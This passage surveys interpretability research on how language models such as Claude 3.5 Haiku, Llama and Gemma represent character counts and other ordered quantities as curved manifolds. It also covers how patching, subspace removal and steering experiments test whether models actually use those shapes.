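Because the fast wave repeats, counts 30 apart are more similar (cosine similarity 0.65) than counts 15 apart (−0.10). In Haiku, the researchers found a milder version of this pattern, which they call ringing. As two counts move apart, their similarity falls, turns negative, and then rises again. The researchers showed that ringing arises naturally when many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions. In a simulation, they placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each attract its nearest neighbours and repel all the others. The points formed a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing.

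The other reason is that the model can rotate a curve with a matrix, which lets it compare two quantities.

### How attention heads sense the end of the line

An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the current token's activation x by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and an earlier token's activation y by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score for that earlier token is

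score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y)

and the head takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores.

To sense the end of a line, a head can compare the count i on the current token with the width k on the last newline token. The score should be high when k is slightly larger than i. If the model represented each quantity along a single direction, the matrices could only stretch and shift them, and the score would essentially be their product. It would keep rising as the count rose, with no peak near the end of the line. If both lie on circles, with α degrees per character, the matrices can rotate one circle relative to the other by a fixed angle. The score is then

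score = cos(α(k − i − c))

where c is the offset set by the rotation. The score is highest when exactly c characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

A single circle would make a very imprecise detector. With α at 2.4° and c at 5, the score is 1 when five characters remain and 0.96 when twelve remain. Adding the faster wave from the previous example lowers the score at twelve to 0.53. So the extra dimensions sharpen the comparison as well as separating neighbouring counts.

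Haiku's heads work much like this. The researchers used the attribution graph to identify a head whose attention depended most on two features, one for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and one for a current count of 35 to 50. They trained another 150 classifiers for the line width and passed both sets of weights through the head's matrices. Each count then aligned best with a width slightly above it. A randomly chosen head from the same layer did not produce this alignment. This is better evidence than a plot of averages because it shows how the model's own matrices transform the two curves.

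One boundary head is not enough, because the first head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so later layers could not have used it alone to distinguish these cases. Haiku has boundary heads at several layers, usually in sets of about three with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of a set's outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the possible distances are evenly spaced. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others had to exist, since one nearly straight output could not produce a curve.

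The model also builds the character count by adding up the outputs of several heads. One head in the first layer attends to the last newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over more recent tokens. A token averages about four characters, so the point where attention leaves the newline gives a rough count, which the head corrects if recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different distances. The summed output of the five main heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reached 0.97.

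### Whether the next word fits

At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If r characters remain and the next word has w characters, the pair can be plotted as the point (r, w). The word does not fit when w is larger than r, so the decision is simple because the straight line w = r separates the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

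The real representations bend a little, so the researchers plotted them in three dimensions and used a plane to separate places where a line break belonged from places where it did not. They found the plane using the average activations for each number of characters remaining and each word length. When they applied it to real tokens, it distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors arise because the researchers had to assume that Haiku always predicted the word that actually followed. They also think this plane is only part of the mechanism, which has to handle words made of several tokens.

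This step can be described just as briefly with features, so a dictionary is not always the more complicated description. The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for producing "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line. It makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

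### A hundred scores or one rotation

The difference is much larger for the boundary heads. Suppose that the dictionary has ten features for the count, with directions dₐ and strengths fₐ, and ten for the line width, with directions e_b and strengths g_b. The part of a head's score that comes from comparing them is

score = Σ fₐ g_b Sₐb, where Sₐb = (W_Q dₐ)·(W_K e_b)

and the sum runs over all pairs. A complete feature-level description of one head therefore lists 100 values of Sₐb, and a set of three heads needs 300. On any one token only about two features of each kind are active, so an attribution graph for a single prompt shows only a few of these pairs. Understanding what the head does on all prompts requires the whole table.

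The table is as accurate as the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. But it presents a single rule as separate facts. The rule is that a pair scores highly when the width is slightly above the count, and the geometric description expresses this directly as a rotation with an offset.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* introduces the term "complexity tax" for the added difficulty of understanding a model through many small pieces when a simpler description exists. The researchers still regard a true and understandable description made of features as a considerable achievement. They also point out that the geometric account, which avoided the tax, took a lot of researchers' time. It was possible because a character count is a known quantity whose values can be listed in order. It is much less clear how to do the same for whatever leads the model to choose the word "aluminum", so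 they relied on features alone for that part of the calculation.

The researchers also needed the features to find the curve, and they describe their success as an example, not a general method. Some steps remain unexplained even for this task, including how Haiku combines the slightly different lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

### Interventions and a visual illusion

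To check that Haiku uses the count, the researchers removed the part of the activation that lies in the leading principal components of the averages, at a single early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers also removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. In general, a subspace that holds one concept could also hold unrelated ones in superposition, but the researchers thought this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token, which makes its dimensions hard to share.

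A finer test changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt from 42 to some other number c:

patched activation = activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average activation over all tokens with count c. The researchers did this at three neighbouring layers and on the last two tokens, "also" and "called", giving "also" a count six lower to keep the two consistent. Changing only the part in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break. Similar interventions on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining also changed the prediction.

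In files that list changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place from which it might make sense to count a line's length. The researchers noticed that some counting heads, which normally attend to the previous newline, attended to "@@" in such files. As another test, they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it there too, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

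They compared this with 180 two-character insertions. The probability of a line break was originally 0.79. Most insertions lowered it only moderately, and a line break usually remained the most likely token. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols, such as "}}" and "||". Insertions that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower the probability more. The researchers compare the effect to visual illusions in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

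### Line breaks in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers could not repeat these measurements on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table shows the layer where the probe did best. For Gemma 3 and GPT-2, the first column gives the range across models of different sizes.

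| Model | Line breaks predicted (%) | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1 | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8 | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 to 75.1 | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8 |

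Most of the models can do the task, and the averages for each count form smooth, ordered curves in all but the weakest. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the amount of wrapped text in the training data matters more.

The probe's score is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia-160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410M but predicts little more than half as many breaks. Gemma 3 4B has one of the lowest scores, yet it predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks, as did every other Gemma 3 model tested. Its R² could be low because the model represents the count along a curve, which a probe flattens by reading only one direction. Noise or a count spread over several layers could also explain it.

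In the original result, the researchers could read the count in Haiku almost perfectly after layer 1, but in the open models the probe never did best in either of the first two layers.

Sinii and Balagansky also examined published SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. They averaged each feature's strength at each position and selected the features that varied most. Many were active over a limited range of positions, and the peaks of the top 20 covered almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma 2, the subspace spanned by the selected features contained nearly all of the curve, which agrees with the result for Haiku. The automatic descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting, so someone searching the descriptions for a character counter could easily overlook these features.

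The evidence for a helix in these models is weaker. In Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, the curve turns at a rate of one full circle per 154 to 155 characters. Sinii and Balagansky note that this matches the length of the lines, which were all 150 characters long. PCA tends to produce waves that fit the range of the data, so the period may come from the choice of line length. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer range in Llama 3.1 8B. A helix with a period of 155 characters explained 69% of the variance in three dimensions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The fit was worse over the longer range because the curve did not make a second turn, and a single turn is not enough to distinguish a helix from a simple bend.

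Todd and colleagues confirmed that Llama needs the count. They removed the three leading principal components of the averages at layer 5 and measured how far the model's line breaks fell from the right place. For lines of 150 characters, the error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. They then removed three directions found by probes, one trained to predict the count and two trained to predict the sine and cosine of its angle. This had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, even though the count probe had an R² of 0.86. The model apparently did not depend on the directions that the probes used to predict the count well.

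They also trained Llama to move its activations towards an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training the activations so that a single linear probe gave the right count lowered the error almost as much, to 7.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the count clearer, and only a little from the helix. When they copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed other parts of the activation that matter for the task.

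### Neurons that divide the curve

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked whether the pieces of the curve come from the dictionary or from the model. They studied Gemma 3 4B on the text of *Pride and Prejudice*, wrapped at 30 to 80 characters. They used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a layer's MLP from its input. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, using thousands of neurons.

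Of the eight features at layer 20 with the clearest peaks at particular positions in the line, seven closely followed the activity of a single neuron. In these cases the model's neurons already divide the curve into overlapping ranges, so the dictionary did not create the fragmentation. The pattern was weaker in a broader set of features. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for a peak, and only 27 of them had encoder weights that closely matched those of a single neuron. The dictionary also sometimes adds fragments. For example, one neuron at layer 21 had two matching features with slightly different peaks.

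Like Sinii and Balagansky, they found the clearest representation of the count in Gemma 3 late in the model. The averages formed a smooth spiral only at around layers 18 to 22, whereas in the early layers they looked like a line compressed at one end. Yet the count subspace had a stronger effect on the model's predictions in layers 0 to 5. Choosing a layer by its probe score or PCA plot can therefore miss the layers that matter most for the task.

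### Counting down in other tasks

The comparison of two curves also appears outside line-breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. They found three attention heads at layer 18 that responded to the distance from the end of the sentence. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

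The heads also worked when the model had to infer the length. The researchers gave it two random strings of equal length, followed by the beginning of a third. They replaced the activations on the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

In these prompts, the heads' keys formed one curve for the target length and their queries formed another for the current position. In two of the heads, each position aligned best with the target length equal to it. In the third, each position aligned best with a somewhat longer target, so that head responded earlier. The similarities showed ringing, as in Haiku.

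Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from these heads' outputs and ran them on 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 conversations to see where else the model uses the heads. The probes were active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles, and cells in plain-text tables. This is good evidence that the mechanism is not limited to Haiku or to line breaks, but the replication is not fully independent because Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the original study.

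## Testing whether the model uses the shape

To test whether a model uses a shape that a probe or plot has revealed, researchers change an activation as the model runs and observe the output, as in the line-breaking study. Removing a subspace tests only whether the model depends on something in it. To test whether the arrangement of the points matters, researchers can move an activation along a curve.

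### Removing a subspace

To remove a subspace, as Kumar and colleagues did in their arithmetic test, researchers replace the part of the activation that lies in it with its average:

patched = x − PPᵀ(x − x̄)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and x̄ is the average activation over many inputs. If the model then does worse at a task, it needed something in the subspace.

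The usual control, removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, is lenient because a random six-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space holds only about 0.15% of the variance on average. A fairer control also matches the amount of variance removed.

Removal deletes the whole subspace that contains a curve, so the result would be the same if the points filled a disk instead of lying on a circle. A removal that doesn't hurt performance is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace. The model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

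### Patching one direction

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it. To patch a single direction v of length one, researchers run the model on a source input and a base input, then change the base activation to

patched = x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base)v

If v represents the day, patching from a text about Friday into a text about Monday should make the model answer as if the day were Friday. This test is stricter than removal because the model has to give a particular answer to pass.

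Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction so that the patched model gives the predicted answers as often as possible. Unlike a linear probe, which is fitted to the activations, DAS is fitted to the effect of the patch. The basic controls are to test the direction on held-out examples and to compare it with random directions.

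DAS can succeed through a direction that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed. Suppose that a network represents an input a as the activation (a, 0, a) and computes its output as

output = 2x₂ + x₃

The output always equals *a* and comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

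Suppose we patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a source with a = 7 into a base with a = 3. The activation changes from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as the source's. But the third coordinate, the only one the network uses without the patch, is still 3. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first coordinate to change the second from 0 to 2.

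Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to represent the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. They usually have about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the layer's output. The researchers consider the residual stream less prone to it, and they found a direction there and confirmed its role by studying how other parts of the model used it.

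Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could instead have two subspaces that both represent the information and normally cancel out, but they find this implausible because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would need such a pair. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov and colleagues' definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an illusion, but on either view a successful patch needs supporting evidence about the model's own heads and neurons.

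### Patching the whole activation or subspace

A useful reference for a learned direction is a patch of the entire activation at the same place, which involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used it to study why a learned direction often changes the output more than the whole activation does. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the direction and rate at which the output responds to small changes. Then, approximately,

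effect of the whole activation = w·Δ

effect of one direction d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining directions push the output the opposite way.

For example, suppose w and Δ are unit vectors 80° apart. Patching the whole activation has an effect of cos 80°, or 0.17. Patching only the direction halfway between them has an effect of cos² 40°, or 0.59, and patching only the direction at right angles to that one has an effect of −0.41. Training that rewards a larger effect will lead to the halfway direction, although the model's normal computation includes the components along both directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output in tasks with two possible answers, so the angle in this example is realistic.

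In six small models, patching the direction found by DAS with its usual loss had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. For example, at the word "cherished" in a film review, in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while patching the DAS direction had 86%. Most of the difference arose because later tokens attended more to the word. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess.

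They recommend reporting the ratio of the learned direction's effect to the whole activation's effect. If the direction has an effect but the whole activation has none, the direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that place. This check cannot detect every illusion. For example, the misleading direction in the three-coordinate example has the same effect as the whole activation. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole activation without being an illusion. Makelov and colleagues' confirmed residual-stream direction reduced the model's preference for the original answer by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

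Between these extremes, researchers can patch a subspace of several dimensions, such as the plane of the weekday circle, by replacing its coordinates with those from another input. This tests whether the position in the plane determines the answer, but not whether the circle matters, because moving from Monday's point to Friday's would work equally well if the seven points were scattered at random. Subspaces learned by DAS can also have inflated effects. To test the curve itself, researchers have to move the activation to points on the curve between those for the weekdays.

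### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two paths between the same endpoints. The straight path is

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

with t going from 0 to 1. The curved path uses a function s that gives the point on the curve for each value u:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

A straight line between two points on a curve can run far from the curve itself. If the weekdays formed a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, where the model's activations don't normally fall.

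The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B simple sums with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's normal output probabilities. For every pair of values, they replaced the activation with 50 points along each path and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts.

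On the curved path, the probability moved through neighbouring answers in order. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the days or months. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers added up their distances from the curve of normal outputs, using

distance(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where p and q are two sets of probabilities.

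They also tested the reverse direction by taking a path along the curve of normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring these to follow the activation curve. The last two columns of the table show how closely both the activations they found and the straight path followed the activation curve.

| Concept | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | R² of activations found from outputs | R² of straight path |
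|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The reverse test is the stronger evidence. The curved path from Monday to Thursday is built to pass through or close to the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is not surprising that the model gives those answers on the way. The straight path leaves the region of normal activations, which could disrupt a model however it computes. A smooth change in the answer also does not show that the points between two days have a meaning of their own. Gupta and colleagues, whose weekday study the first section describes, found that the halfway point between two days hardly changed the hour that Llama predicted.

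*The Shape of Beliefs* reports a case where the straight path unintentionally changes a second quantity. Llama-3.2-1B read numbers drawn from a normal distribution and learned to predict the next one with roughly the right mean and standard deviation. The researchers tried to move its predictions from a mean of 300 towards 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. A straight step towards the average activation for a mean of 700 made the standard deviation much larger. Following the curve through the average activations for intermediate means kept it much closer to 100.

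Steering with the difference between the probe weight vectors for 300 and 700 also pushed the model towards distributions with the wrong spread. Steering along a smooth path through the weight vectors for the intermediate means preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500.

### Adding months in base ten

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by turning halfway around that circle.

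They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to follow the information through the model. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could separately patch the starting month and the number of months to add, with over 95% success. After that MLP, they could patch the answer with 100% success. But at the last token, where the addition takes place, probes did not reliably find the answers arranged in a circle until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five leading principal components, so they could have missed a small circle.

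Patches between tasks give more convincing evidence. The researchers patched the relevant subspace of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model represents the sum as an ordinary number at this stage, it should answer February. Patches from addition produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours, and for months they did about as well as the unpatched model.

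In the opposite direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Patches from month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September and would share a point on a circle with twelve steps. DAS had learned the subspaces separately for each task, so it had not been trained to make these patches work.

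The model still uses circles for the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition alone, then used the probes to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, so the circles may not fully control the answer.

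They also identified 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that compute the sum. These neurons fall into groups, each handling one period. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. When Todd and colleagues trained the model further on month problems, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 became clearer, but those with other periods did not.

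These results explain why Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could solve calendar problems but failed at equivalent sums written as modular arithmetic. They are also compatible with the steering experiments, because Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations at layer 28, after the model had converted the sum to a day or month. Their curve therefore describes how the model represents the answer rather than how the model calculates it.

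### Comparing two numbers with two directions

Some operations need only one direction of a curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. A PCA plot shows each number's activations on a curve, but the model seems to compare the numbers in four steps that use little of that shape:

1. At layer 13, the activation on the first number represents its size along one direction, u. The activation on the second number uses another direction, v₂.
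2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second, along a new direction, v₁.
3. The residual stream adds the two: x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂). Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ generally rise with them, though not in equal steps.
4. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine the results and write the answer along a single direction.

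Since v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, each pair of numbers has its own position in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

In the patching experiments, the base prompt might contain 12 and 61, and the source prompt 99 and 61. Patching u from the source should make the model treat the first number as the larger one. It then answers 12, not 99, because the patch changes which number it selects but not the value it reads out. The table gives the proportion of 400 held-out cases in which the answer began with the predicted digit.

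| Patched part | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| u, on the first number | 0.940 | not tested |
| Whole layer 13 activation, on the first number | 0.072 | not tested |
| v₁, from the head's output | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₂ | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| v₁ and v₂, as two separate patches | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| Plane of v₁ and v₂ | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole layer 14 activation, on the second number | 0.825 | 0.985 |

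The plane is better evidence than u, although u has the most striking score, 0.940. DAS learned u to produce exactly this change, and patching the whole activation at the same place almost never produced it, which is the pattern that Tanyel and Ayvaz warn about. The plane worked nearly as well as the whole activation, with two dimensions instead of 3,584. It also relies less on DAS, since v₂ is the first principal component of the activations on the second number.

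The plane also changed the comparison without changing the number itself. When the researchers scored the complete answer instead of its first digit, the plane's success rate with the second number stayed at 0.940, while the whole activation's fell to 0.115. The whole activation brought over digits from the source. In one case, the base prompt contained 55 and 33, the source had 70 in place of 33, and the model answered 30.

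Hindupur and colleagues also identified 12 neurons in the two MLPs that respond to positions in this plane. Holding their activity at its unpatched level greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane, so the patch acts through specific parts of the model. With three numbers, the model still used one direction for each, and it encoded whether the second and third were the largest so far.

The experiments show that these directions are enough to change the answer, but not that the model needs them. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and the risk that DAS found a shortcut. They limit their claim to comparisons of ordered quantities.

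### Order and identity in one curve

If a direction is enough to compare numbers, the rest of the curve may serve another purpose. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, tested this idea in a very small model that reads 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and gives the largest so far at each step, with over 99.9% accuracy. The model has to select the largest number and then report which number it is.

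The model represents each number i as a learned vector of 128 values, Eᵢ. Its single attention layer scores each earlier number k by the dot product E_q·E_k, where q is the current number. The output layer scores each answer j by the dot product of the attention layer's output and another learned vector, Uⱼ.

To select the largest number, the model could place all the numbers on one ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. The researchers proved that this is the most economical arrangement for selection, in the sense that it keeps the lists as short as possible. But it makes the numbers impossible to identify. If Eᵢ = aᵢp, the score for answer j is aᵢ(p·Uⱼ), and the same j has the highest score for every i. The model therefore needs a second part:

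Eᵢ = aᵢp + rᵢ

where aᵢ gives the order and rᵢ, at right angles to p, helps to identify the number. In the trained model, p is the first principal component and holds 70% of the variance. The remaining part is curved.

The task does not require that curve, because the straight line Eᵢ = ip + r would be enough, where r is a fixed direction at right angles to p and both have length one. Attention would score number k as qk + 1, which is highest for the largest k. If the output layer used Uⱼ = jp − (j²/2)r, answer j would score ij − j²/2, which is highest when j equals i. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the curve may come from properties of the data instead.

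To test the two parts separately, the researchers took the second number in a sequence and replaced either its order part or the remainder with that of a larger number. Suppose the original number is 300, the larger number is 700, and 500 appears later. If the order part comes from 700, the model should keep answering 300 after 500 appears, because it treats 300 as larger than 500. If the remainder comes from 700, the model should answer 700 at first but switch to 500 as usual.

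| Patched part | Selection changed as predicted | Identity changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Order part | 40% | under 1% |
| Remainder | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole activation | nearly always | nearly always |

Patching the second principal component or a random direction changed neither, though these patches were also smaller. The separation is clear, but the order patch failed at most of the positions. It failed especially often when the numbers were close together, where the model spreads its attention over several of them.

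A linear probe for the number's value had an R² of 0.981, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the order direction was only 0.216. Since 0.216² is less than 0.05, over 95% of the squared length of the probe's weight vector lay in the remainder. A probe can use the remainder, which also helps to identify the number. Someone who used this probe to look for the direction the model uses for comparison would mostly find directions it uses for something else.

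### Whether the whole curve is the right unit

Wurgaft and colleagues propose that positions along a curve are the right units for explaining what a model computes. One reason is that a complicated enough mapping can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm. Requiring the units to follow a curve fitted to normal activations rules out some of these meaningless mappings.

Hindupur, Fel and Ba propose that an intervention doesn't have to preserve a manifold's shape, because a model can flatten the manifold for one operation and use the other dimensions for another. They compare the manifold to clay rather than a crystal. Their order patch combined one number's order with another number's identity. This usually gives a point off the curve, but the patch still had the predicted effect in many cases.

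The experiments do not contradict each other, because they tested different operations. Wurgaft and colleagues changed which day or month the model named, so every value had to remain distinguishable. A model needs only the order of two numbers to decide which is larger. The attention heads in the line-breaking study needed the curves to detect a particular difference between two quantities. It is unclear how often large models use different components of a curve for different operations, since the clearest demonstration comes from a model with one attention layer. Researchers could test this in Qwen by patching the part of each number's activation outside u and v₂, and checking whether the model reports a different value but still selects the same number.

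It is therefore sometimes fine for a linear probe to flatten a curve. Along the axis of the helix of a hundred numbers described earlier, the positions of two numbers ten apart differ by seven times the noise in their difference, so a probe that reads only this direction can compare them almost perfectly, though it usually can't recover the exact number. A model could compare prices without using the turns of the helix, but it would need them to find the last digit.

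If a sparse dictionary's features tile the curve in the running-maximum model, each feature's direction contains both order and identity. Replacing the feature for numbers around 300 with the one for numbers around 700 would then change both, so the experiment could not show that the model uses them separately. But features that each cover a small range can sometimes match a model's computation, since Qwen's neurons compare numbers within limited ranges before combining the results.

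Researchers can test whether a straight line or a curve is the right description for a given operation, which an R² or a plot can't determine, by patching the candidate direction and the rest of the curve separately and measuring how each affects every operation of interest. They also need to patch the whole activation and random directions of similar size as baselines. If the candidate direction changes which number the model selects and the remainder changes only the value it reports, a straight line is the right description for comparing the numbers but not for producing the answer.
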